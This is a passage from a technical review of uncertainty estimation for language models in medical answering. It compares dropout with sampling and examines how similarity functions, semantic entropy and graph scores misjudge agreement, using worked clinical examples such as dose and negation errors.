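p(y | x) = Πₜ ∫ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, ωₜ) q(ωₜ) dωₜ

The second formula also describes ordinary sampling from a single network whose token probabilities are averages over dropout masks. The answers alone therefore can't show how much of their disagreement came from dropout.

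Keeping one dropout mask for a whole answer can produce a very different set of answers from drawing fresh masks as the answer is generated. Suppose an answer involves five choices between wording that fits pneumonia and wording that fits a clot. With half the masks, the model chooses the pneumonia wording with a probability of 0.9 each time, and with the other half it chooses the clot wording with the same probability. If each answer keeps its mask, about 30% of the answers fit pneumonia throughout and another 30% fit a clot throughout. With fresh masks, each wording has a 50% chance at every choice, and only 3% of the answers fit pneumonia throughout. Real answers would be more coherent than this, because later choices depend on earlier ones, but the effects of fresh masks still tend to average out within an answer.

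A standard dropout layer draws a new mask every time it runs, so leaving dropout on gives a new mask at each token. Earlier masks can still affect later tokens, because programs usually store the network's intermediate results for the question instead of recomputing them. To keep a mask fixed, a programmer has to store either the mask or the random seed that produced it. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026), which uses dropout as a controlled source of randomness in training, stores the seed.

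### Dropout and temperature together

With greedy decoding, any differences between answers come from dropout, apart from the small rounding effects described earlier. Adding temperature sampling introduces a second source of variation. If dropout removes the "pneumonia" unit in 10% of runs, the probability that two runs choose the same diagnosis is:

| | Dropout off | Dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 82% |
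| Temperature of 1 | 47% | 44% |

Temperature alone brings agreement down to 47%, so a researcher who saw only the 44% might overestimate how much uncertainty about the diagnosis comes from the network's weights.

The law of total variance gives the exact split. Let S be any number computed from an answer, such as 1 if it names pneumonia and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | ω)] + Var(E[S | ω])

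The first term is the variation from word choice under a given mask, averaged over masks. The second is the variation between masks. In the example, the total is 0.240, and the second term accounts for 0.011 of it, or about 5%.

The control for a run with dropout and temperature sampling uses the same temperature and number of answers, with dropout off. It estimates how much the answers would vary from sampling alone. Greedy decoding with dropout on is a useful second check, though the output shows only which token was most likely at each step, not how large its lead was.

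Liu, Pourreza and colleagues ran the first control in an experiment that used random noise instead of dropout. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat 1,319 school mathematics problems, ten times each at a temperature of 0.5, and used disagreement between the final answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.761 with noise and 0.716 without it, so temperature alone produced more than four-fifths of the improvement over chance.

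### Which current models have dropout to leave on

Most developers now train large language models without dropout. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) worked with eight open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Olmo, Qwen and Seed families. According to the models' technical manuals, none had dropout in training. They cite Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as an exception, a large model that uses dropout.

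Developers stopped using dropout because its purpose was to reduce overfitting, and a network trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning (*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) tested this by training BERT and two sizes of a text generator called Pythia with various amounts of dropout. The networks did better without dropout on language modelling, grammar, question answering and inference.

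Published configuration files for Llama-type models list one dropout rate, for attention, and set it to 0.0. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues describe the Llama family as having no dropout layers. Either way, switching a Llama model to training mode, the usual way to leave dropout on, drops no units.

This makes it easy to think Monte Carlo dropout is running when it isn't. If a researcher tries to enable dropout in a Llama model and generates five answers at a temperature of 0.7, the answers will differ, but only because the words are sampled at random. A simple test is to run the same text through the network twice and compare the raw scores for the next token. If they are identical, no dropout is active.

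Fine-tuning can bring some dropout back. Many developers adapt a general model to medicine with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. For an input x, a layer then outputs

Wx + s · BA · drop(x)

where s is a fixed scale and drop(x) is the input after optional dropout. The dropout affects only the correction. Everything the model learned before fine-tuning passes through W unchanged.

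Suppose the frozen weights contribute 2.4 to the "pneumonia" score of 2.5 and the correction contributes 0.1. Even if dropout removed the whole correction, the probability of "pneumonia" would fall only from 0.64 to 0.61. The passes would agree closely whether or not the original model's answer was well founded. A model fine-tuned on radiology reports could therefore appear very certain about a drug interaction that was covered only in its original training, even if it had learned that interaction incorrectly. Developers also often add the correction into W after fine-tuning, which removes the dropout layer.

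### Forcing dropout on a model trained without it

A researcher can still raise the attention dropout rate above zero or add code that zeroes units elsewhere. But if the model was trained without dropout, the Bayesian justification doesn't apply, because it relies on dropout training to fit q to the posterior. The masks are then random perturbations, and variation between passes measures how sensitive the answer is to them. That sensitivity might still predict errors, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

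Turning on dropout in a network trained without it may also lower accuracy, because some units may rely heavily on particular other units. When Liu, Pourreza and colleagues randomly dropped 1% of the outputs in some of a model's upper layers, its accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. When they instead added a little noise to the outputs, accuracy was 70.8%. They suggest that noise disturbs the information in a unit while dropout removes it. They report only accuracy for the dropout run, so disagreement between the model's answers might still have predicted its errors well.

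Other models have tolerated far more dropout on an easier task. Fornasiere and colleagues applied dropout to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked simple questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Llama 3.1 8B still answered at least 95% correctly at a dropout rate of 0.46, and Seed-OSS-36B did so at 0.86. But the rest of the prompt was intact, and a model can lose a lot of detail about a sentence and still recognise that it mentions dogs. Less dropout would probably be enough to make it misread a drug dose.

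Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) use forced dropout when training a small model to imitate a larger one in *Distilling What Matters*. They skip training examples on which the larger model is unusually uncertain and the smaller one is not. Every pass runs on the same existing text, so they can compute the mutual information at each token and average it over the text. They set attention dropout to 0.1 and argue that this gives a usable signal even in models supplied with dropout disabled.

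They checked this claim on GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B. Over three passes, the probability of the top token moved by an average of 0.074 and 0.079, respectively, and all 500 test texts had a mutual information above zero. But both are older models that come with some dropout by default, so the check doesn't cover models without it, which matter most here. Random damage to almost any network would also produce some variation.

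The size of the signal also depends on the dropout rate the researcher picks. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that mutual information, computed from 100 passes per token, rises steadily with this rate. Sengupta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each value only with earlier values from the same model.

Leaving dropout on can reduce accuracy even in the older, smaller networks where dropout is a standard setting. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 of these networks to label statements true or false, then ran 100 passes with dropout at a rate of 0.1. Ten lost accuracy, and the worst affected, a version of RoBERTa specialised in question answering, fell from 0.735 to 0.497, no better than guessing.

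Those figures probably overstate how much accuracy Monte Carlo dropout loses in normal use. Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracies of individual passes, whereas the usual method averages the predictions before measuring accuracy, which can cancel some of the errors. Dropout may also not have been fully off in their "off" condition, since the accuracy of one network, ALBERT, still varied from run to run.

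### Precedents in translation and summarisation

Researchers working on machine translation were the first to compare whole texts generated with dropout, and they used networks trained with dropout. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict a translation's quality without a reference translation to compare it with. They ran each network 30 times with dropout at 0.3, the rate used in training. Professional translators rated the ordinary translations, made without dropout, on a scale from 0 to 100.

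They used the passes in two ways. One was to keep the ordinary translation fixed and have each masked network compute its probability, which avoids the problem of diverging texts. The other was to let each pass write its own translation and average the similarity over all pairs, the same idea as the mean pairwise similarity of medical answers. The correlations with the human ratings were:

| Translation | Probability, dropout off | Average probability, dropout on | Variance of probability (sign reversed) | Similarity of dropout translations |
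|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala to English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.307 | 0.513 |
| Nepali to English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.299 | 0.600 |
| Estonian to English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.356 | 0.612 |
| Romanian to English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.332 | 0.669 |
| English to German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| English to Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.232 | 0.313 |

Similarity predicted translation quality better than the ordinary probability for every language pair except English to German. Most of the German translations were good, with an average rating of 85, which left little variation in quality to predict. The variance, the most direct measure of disagreement about a fixed text, did worse than the ordinary probability for every pair.

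One of the Estonian sentences was about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika. With dropout left on, the network's translations included "There will be a silver bullet and a candle from Tanzer" and "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For a sentence it translated well, the versions differed only in details such as "gap" instead of "split".

*Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) extended these measures by using the standard deviation of the similarities as well as their mean. It compared the dropout translations both with each other and with the ordinary translation.

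Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, tried to detect inputs unlike the training data. They trained a network to translate German into English and also gave it Dutch, which shares many words with German. For each sentence, they generated translations under different dropout masks using beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step and returns the best-scoring one, without choosing words at random. Their disagreement score clearly separated the two languages. When sentences were grouped by length, the lowest average score for a Dutch group (4,772) was well above the highest for a German group (2,794).

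On familiar kinds of text, the benefit of dropout depended on the amount of training data. In a model trained on 4.6 million English-German sentence pairs, dropout did slightly worse than the ordinary beam-search score at identifying good translations. With much smaller training sets, such as 133,000 English-Vietnamese pairs, it began to do better, as one would expect if the disagreement reflected epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that dropout in a medical model would be most useful on rare diseases and unusual kinds of document.

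Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Should We Trust This Summary?*, applied the same approach to BART and PEGASUS, two networks that summarise text. They generated 10 or 20 summaries of each document using beam search with dropout left on. Discarding the half of the documents whose summaries disagreed most raised PEGASUS's score for word overlap with human summaries by 16% on BBC articles and by 36% on emails, where the "summary" was a subject line of about four words. Choosing the summary most similar to the others also raised scores slightly, for example from 42.7 to 43.1 for BART on the BBC articles.

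Word overlap is a weak standard for medicine, where a summary can match the reference in every word but "not". Gidiotis and Tsoumakas also didn't test whether a score that takes less computation, such as the ordinary probability of the summary, would have caught the same bad summaries. Their equations assume the weights stay fixed throughout each summary, but they describe only turning the dropout layers on, which by default gives a new dropout mask at each token.

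### Comparisons with sampling

Fomicheva and colleagues compared dropout with sampling on 400 Estonian sentences. The probability of a translation correlated with its human rating at 0.482 for beam search, 0.526 for dropout and 0.533 for sampling. But sampling produced much worse translations, with an average rating of 42 instead of 59. Each correlation is for the probability of a single translation, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated sampling would have given a better measure of agreement than repeated dropout.

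For large language models, the closest test is the noise experiment by Liu, Pourreza and colleagues. They chose noise because dropout training is missing from so many models. For each answer, their program draws a small random number for every unit in a layer and adds the same numbers in roughly the top third of the layers, at every token. The perturbation therefore lasts for the whole answer, like a fixed mask. The program then samples tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers, without and with noise, was:

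| Model | School mathematics | Commonsense questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

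Noise improved detection in almost every case, but the gains on trivia were at most 0.019. Trivia questions ask for a short fact, so they probably resemble a question about a drug's side effects more than the mathematics problems do. A score based on how similar the answers' wording was also improved slightly on trivia, from 0.774 to 0.789 for Llama-2-7B.

Noise seems to offer a benefit that a higher temperature, which also adds randomness, does not. On the mathematics problems, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 brought a further improvement, while raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1 without noise did not. Disagreement under noise alone had a correlation of only 0.58 with disagreement under temperature alone, so the two flag partly different problems. However, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each model and dataset but kept the temperature at 0.5 in the main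 comparison, which gave noise an advantage.

For Llama-3.2-3B on the mathematics problems, using the same noise in every layer gave an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.802 for independent noise in each layer. They attribute the difference to independent disturbances partly cancelling out. The effects of dropout masks that change at every token might also partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

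These results support perturbing a network's internal calculations, but they don't show that dropout itself beats temperature sampling in a large model. The models were also small by current standards, and none of the questions were medical.

Dropout and noise injection both require access to the network. A hospital that uses a closed model through an interface sends and receives text, sometimes with token probabilities. It can't switch off units or find out whether the developer trained the model with dropout, but it can ask the question again and, if the provider allows it, change the temperature. This is one reason sampling replaced dropout in work on generated text. Researchers could still compare several answers, as Fomicheva and colleagues had done, but the weights were now the same for every answer, so the variational argument no longer applied.

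## Measuring agreement: average similarity and its spread

A program turns a set of answers into a confidence score by giving each pair of answers a similarity score and then combining the similarity scores. The steps are the same whether the answers come from dropout or from temperature sampling. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that researchers have mostly worked on new ways of combining the scores, and have borrowed models built for other purposes to compare the answers.

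### The similarity matrix

Suppose a model answers a question k times, and let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of answers i and j, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores form a k × k similarity matrix. The diagonal contains each answer's similarity to itself, and the two halves mirror each other if the order of the answers doesn't affect the score. That leaves k(k − 1)/2 distinct pairs, which is 10 for five answers and 190 for twenty.

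Mean pairwise similarity is the average over these pairs:

s̄ = [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ

The spread is their standard deviation:

spread = √( [2 / (k(k − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄)² )

The minimum similarity is the score of the least similar pair. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) mention the variance and the minimum as possible signs of divergence, but use the mean because they found it simple and effective.

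Mean similarity measures how closely the sampled answers agree, so a value of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance of being right. Hobelsberger and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from a small Llama model at a temperature of 0.7. Mean similarity averaged 0.38 on trivia questions, where 51% of the answers were correct, and 0.62 on questions about a given passage, where 83% were correct.

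### The same five answers, split in different ways

Suppose a similarity function gives 0.95 to two answers that name the same diagnosis and 0.80 to two that name different ones. A score as high as 0.80 for different diagnoses is realistic for some of the functions described below.

If four answers are pneumonia and one is a clot in the lung, the four form six agreeing pairs, and the odd one forms four disagreeing pairs with them. The mean is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.89. Other splits give:

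| Split of five answers | Agreeing pairs | Mean | Spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 4 to 1 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.073 | 0.80 |
| 3 to 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.073 | 0.80 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.060 | 0.80 |
| All different | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The spread is zero in both the first and last rows. A system that treated a small spread as confidence would rate five different diagnoses as highly as five identical ones, and higher than a set in which four of the five agree.

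If a is the share of pairs that agree, then in this example

mean = 0.80 + 0.15a
spread = 0.15 √(a(1 − a))

The spread is largest when half the pairs agree. It is the same whether the share of agreeing pairs is 0.6 or 0.4, so the 4–1 and 3–2 splits have the same value. The spread measures how much the scores vary, not how high they are.

Requiring a high mean as well as a small spread solves the problem only if the threshold for the mean suits the similarity function. A rule that accepted a mean above 0.75 and a spread below 0.10 would accept every row of the table.

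The spread can still help interpret a mean. A mean of 0.89 with a spread of 0.073 could come from one answer that differs from the rest. The same mean with almost no spread would suggest that all the pairs of answers differ by about the same amount, perhaps because the model worded one diagnosis in several ways.

A single differing answer is enough to bring the minimum similarity to its lowest value, so a 4–1 split gets the same value as five different diagnoses. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of answers grows, because each extra answer adds pairs that might be unusually dissimilar, so a minimum from twenty answers is not comparable with one from five.

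### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Each of the five answers appears in four of the ten pairs, so if the odd answer had also been pneumonia, four scores would have changed. And if answer 2 names the same diagnosis as answers 1 and 3, then answers 1 and 3 must also match. Ten independent scores, each either high or low, could form 1,024 patterns, but only 52 of these are possible here because there are only 52 ways to sort five answers into groups.

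This makes the mean less precise than the number of pairs suggests. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia 80% of the time and a clot 20% of the time. Over many sets of five sampled answers, the mean pairwise similarity would have a standard deviation of 0.036. Someone who treated the ten pairs as independent would calculate 0.022. The ten pairs are worth about four independent ones, and the 190 pairs from twenty answers are worth about 18. (Four independent pairs would take eight answers, so it still makes sense to compare all the pairs.)

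*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether correct answers resemble the other answers more than incorrect ones do. One version of the test treats each pair's similarity as a separate data point in a t-test, and the paper counts the larger number of data points as an advantage. But a t-test assumes independent observations, and thirty answers to one question form 435 pairs, many of which share an answer. The p-values for individual questions are therefore probably too small, though the reported difference in average similarity may well be real.

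### Word overlap

The simplest similarity functions count shared words. One version of ROUGE-1, a measure for judging summaries, doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. BLEU, a measure for judging translations, uses shared sequences of one to four words and penalises a text that is shorter than the reference.

Three pairs of clinical phrases show the weakness of this approach. "Give 5 mg of morphine now" and "Give 50 mg of morphine now" have six words each and share five, so their ROUGE-1 score is 10/12, or 0.83. "Give the patient morphine now" and "Do not give the patient morphine now" also score 0.83. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but score 0.

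In this example, the BLEU score is 0.54 for the two doses and higher for the opposite instructions, at 0.61 or 0.67 depending on which text is the reference. A program that uses BLEU therefore has to choose which text is the reference or average the two scores.

Preparing the text can remove even the small differences that word counting would detect. *ChatGPT versus UpToDate in Preclinical Medical Education* compared a chatbot's responses with a medical reference work, using a method that gives more weight to rare words. The researchers first deleted all numbers, so that isolated figures such as drug doses wouldn't have a disproportionate influence, and common filler words. These deletions are reasonable for comparing topics, but they make "5 mg" and "50 mg" identical. Many standard lists of filler words include "not", so a program that uses one may also delete negations.

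### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder is a network that converts a text into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. This method doesn't depend on shared words, so it can score "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as related.

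*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) lists cosines for short clinical phrases from two general encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, and one trained on medical text:

| Phrases | MiniLM | MPNet | Medical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack / Myocardial infarction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Renal cell carcinoma / RCC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Bladder / Head-and-neck | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
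| No evidence of tumour / Evidence of tumour | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| History of diabetes / No history of diabetes | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

All three encoders give "no evidence of tumour" and "evidence of tumour" a higher similarity score than the two names for a heart attack. Medical training made the encoder much better at synonyms and abbreviations, but also raised the scores for opposites and for unrelated parts of the body. The researchers chose the medical encoder for their work on pathology reports, and recommended fixed categories with explicit rules wherever a negation matters. These few illustrative pairs show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

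Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how often encoders place a sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence with a similar meaning. The test used a large set of everyday sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1, with a negated version of the first sentence added to each pair. Averaged over the encoders, the negated version was closer to the first sentence than the second sentence was in 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% of near-equivalent pairs, rated above 0.8. In one example, an encoder gave a similarity of 0.82 to two headlines about polar bear research and obesity that people considered almost equivalent, and 0.94 to the first headline and its negation.

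Cao's results also show that the same cosine similarity can mean different things for different encoders. Most encoders gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as unrelated or nearly so, but encoders from the E5 family gave such pairs scores between 0.6 and 1. A mean pairwise similarity of 0.80 could therefore indicate good agreement under one encoder and no agreement under another.

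Encoders also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions with a numerical threshold, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" For that question, an encoder had to place an answer giving a 20% stake closer to the question than the same sentence with 5%. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was 62% on numbers such as 0.8 and no better than guessing on four-digit numbers.

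Deng and colleagues used financial data, though they mention blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 as a clinical case where the same weakness could matter. Their task is also harder than telling 5 mg from 50 mg, because it requires comparing a value with a threshold. An encoder that fails it might still give the two doses different embeddings. But for a consistency score to separate the doses, their embeddings would have to differ by more than ordinary rewording produces.

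Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers to general questions and had a language model replace the key fact in each, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, it replaced "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" as the author of *The Origin of Species*. With a standard encoder, the original and altered answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

Further training can reduce these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses examples written by a language model to train encoders to be more sensitive to negation and hedging, which would help separate "has pneumonia" from "may have pneumonia". Cao instead leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond most to negation.

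### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts together and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "The patient has bacterial pneumonia" implies "the patient has pneumonia", but the reverse isn't true. Programs therefore often run the model in both directions and treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other.

In principle, entailment is the right tool for comparing "give" with "do not give", since these contradict each other however many words they share. For this reason, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) recommends using entailment to detect factual disagreement.

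Entailment models often give low scores to answers that agree. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to each of 1,000 questions with the longest correct one. One pair was "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gave the date of publication. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. In the Darwin example, the longer answer implies the shorter one but not the reverse, because the shorter one omits the date.

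*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a similar problem. Several answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, so the measured disagreement was close to its maximum. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each text and compare only those. This works if only the short answer matters, but in medicine the discarded detail might be the dose. The original measure was also partly right, because the answers did disagree about the details, and the details were false.

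Entailment models also merge answers that differ in meaning. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. On two sets of trivia questions, using this model instead of exact matching slightly lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method. A larger model might do better.

Entailment models also take longer to run than encoders. For 20 answers, an encoder needs 20 runs, one per answer, while an entailment model needs 380 to compare every pair in both directions. On the hardware that Hoche and colleagues used, the entailment model took a little over a second per question, compared with about 0.03 seconds for an encoder.

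### Combining functions

Embeddings tend to overstate agreement and entailment models tend to understate it, so some researchers combine the two scores. Li and Du take their geometric mean. If "give" and "do not give" had an embedding score of 0.96 and an entailment score of 0.01, the combined score would be √(0.96 × 0.01), or about 0.10.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, used a stricter rule for medical questions with five answers each. They scored similarity with an entailment model and a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and outputs a similarity score. Neither model was trained specifically on medicine, and they worried that such models might give high scores to everything, so they took the lower of the two scores. This reduces false agreement but increases false disagreement, because the score can drop when just one model fails to recognize an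 abbreviation.

A program could also ask a large language model to judge the similarity. For *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), researchers had Llama 3.1 copy radiology reports with one negation changed, such as "broken arm" to "no broken arm", then asked several language models to rate the similarity of each pair out of 10. Llama 3.1 did best, but still often gave high scores to pairs with clinically important differences. Newer models may do better.

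### Long answers with one changed sentence

Longer answers make all these problems worse. If two 200-word answers differ only in that one has "with" where the other has "without", their ROUGE-1 score is 0.995.

Embeddings can dilute the difference in much the same way. Suppose an encoder simply adds up the embeddings of ten unrelated sentences, and those embeddings all have equal length. If one sentence changes to its opposite and the cosine between the two versions is 0.96, the cosine between the full answers is (9 + 0.96)/10, or 0.996. Among five such answers, one with the opposite advice would lower the mean pairwise similarity by less than 0.002, and ordinary rewording could easily change it by more. Real encoders are more complicated, but they also have to fit the whole text into one list of numbers.

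*MedFabric* (2026) contains real medical sentences with edits of this kind. One edit swaps "with" and "without", another changes a numerical threshold on a scan, and others replace one immune protein with another or change a higher transfusion rate to a lower one. Each edit changes a single token and leaves the sentence fluent.

Entailment models have the opposite difficulty with long answers. Almost any two long answers will each contain a detail that the other lacks, so two-way entailment may fail for every pair even when all the answers give the same advice. A program can split the answers into separate claims and compare those, but this requires a reliable way to split them.

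### Semantic entropy: counting meanings

Semantic entropy replaces the average similarity with a count of distinct meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. A program samples several answers, puts answers that imply each other into the same group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

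SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The original version estimates it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers. The discrete version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works with a closed model that returns only text.

For a 4–1 split among five answers, discrete semantic entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. A 3–2 split gives 0.97 bits, and five different answers give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five. Unlike the spread, semantic entropy is highest when all the answers differ, as a measure of uncertainty should be.

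In this idealised example, mean pairwise similarity ranks all seven possible splits of five answers in the same order as semantic entropy. The benefit of semantic entropy comes from the grouping, which turns similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.80 into "same" and "different". This removes the variation in wording within each group, but only if the grouping is right. If the program groups answers by embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.75, all five diagnoses fall into one group and the entropy is zero. With a threshold of 0.97, even five matching answers form five groups.

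*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that grouping also requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Judgments about clinical language don't always meet this requirement. A model might accept "pneumonia" and "chest infection" as equivalent, and "chest infection" and "bronchitis", but not "pneumonia" and "bronchitis".

Suppose the program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If "chest infection" comes first, "pneumonia" and "bronchitis" both join it, and the entropy is zero. If "pneumonia" comes first, "bronchitis" starts a second group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Li and Du criticise this dependence on order. *HEDGE* (2025) avoids it by merging all answers connected by a chain of equivalent pairs, but then "pneumonia" and "bronchitis" always count as one diagnosis.

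Semantic entropy estimated from only a few answers is also too low on average, because rare meanings may not turn up. The model that diagnoses pneumonia 80% of the time has a true entropy of 0.72 bits. In about a third of sets of five answers, every answer is the same and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.55 bits. Mean pairwise similarity doesn't have this bias, although any single set of five can still give a misleading value.

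McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall with five open models at a temperature of 1, using an estimate from 100 answers as the reference. The estimate from ten answers was generally too low, and the largest errors were on biomedical questions. The mean squared error on those questions was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model, compared with at most 0.68 on HotpotQA, a set of general questions. Some of the biomedical questions have many acceptable answers, which may explain part of the difference.

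McCabe and colleagues base their correction on a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If k answers contain m meanings, and f of these meanings occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is mk/(k − f). The 4–1 split gives 2 × 5/4, or 2.5, because the single differing answer suggests that other meanings might still appear. The 3–2 split gives 2. The formula divides by zero when all five answers have different meanings, so they use a graph-based score instead. Their combined method reduced the error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83.

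### Graph-based scores

Graph-based scores try to count meanings without forcing each answer into a group. They treat the answers as points and the similarity scores as the strengths of the links between them. If W is the similarity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of W, the normalised graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

If the answers fall into groups with a similarity of 1 inside each group and 0 between them, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group, and all its other eigenvalues are 1. The score

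U = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

therefore equals the number of groups. With less clear-cut similarities, it gives a fractional number of meanings. For the five answers, with each one counted as fully similar to itself, it depends heavily on the similarity function:

| Split of five answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | U with 0.95 inside groups, 0.80 between | U with 0.95 inside groups, 0.05 between |
|---|---|---|---|
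| All the same | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.52 | 1.16 | 2.74 |
| All different | 2.32 | 1.19 | 4.17 |

The score is close to the true number of meanings when the similarity function clearly separates different diagnoses. But with the typical embedding scores from the earlier example, five different diagnoses score only 1.19.

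*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also lists scores based on an answer's degree, the total strength of its links. These scores can identify which answer differs most from the rest. In the 4–1 split, each pneumonia answer has an average similarity of 0.91 to the others, and the answer that disagrees has 0.80. Kernel language entropy converts the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to one, then computes the entropy of those eigenvalues. Li and Du let each answer belong partly to several groups and use a form of entropy with a setting that adjusts how much rare meanings count.

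Hoche and colleagues tested whether how scores are combined matters more than how answers are compared. They trained an encoder on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions so that its similarity scores would depend on the key fact rather than the wording. For answers that differed only in that fact, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Short and long versions of a correct answer scored 0.80, compared with 0.29 from the entailment model.

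They then put the new encoder into existing methods and sampled 20 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and that of kernel language entropy from about 0.68 to 0.756. With the new encoder, all the methods that compare several answers scored between 0.724 and 0.759, so changing how the answers were compared made more difference than changing the formula. Raising the grouping threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 made about as much difference, increasing the AUROC of a close variant of semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751. The questions were general, some about images, and the new encoder was not specially trained on doses or clinical negation.

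## A published example: five similar answers about Alzheimer's disease

*A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (Nourmohammadi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering system that combines Monte Carlo dropout with response consistency. The system leaves dropout on in a text generator, compares the answers by their embeddings and treats close agreement as confidence. The paper reports the resulting scores for one question, about the early signs of Alzheimer's disease.

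### How the system uses uncertainty

Nourmohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek R1 on more than 20,000 medical questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. Their system uses Llama and DeepSeek R1. Llama writes a step-by-step answer, and a search program sends the user's question to PubMed, a database of medical articles, which returns up to three article identifiers. DeepSeek R1 then revises the answer, and a human expert can review it.

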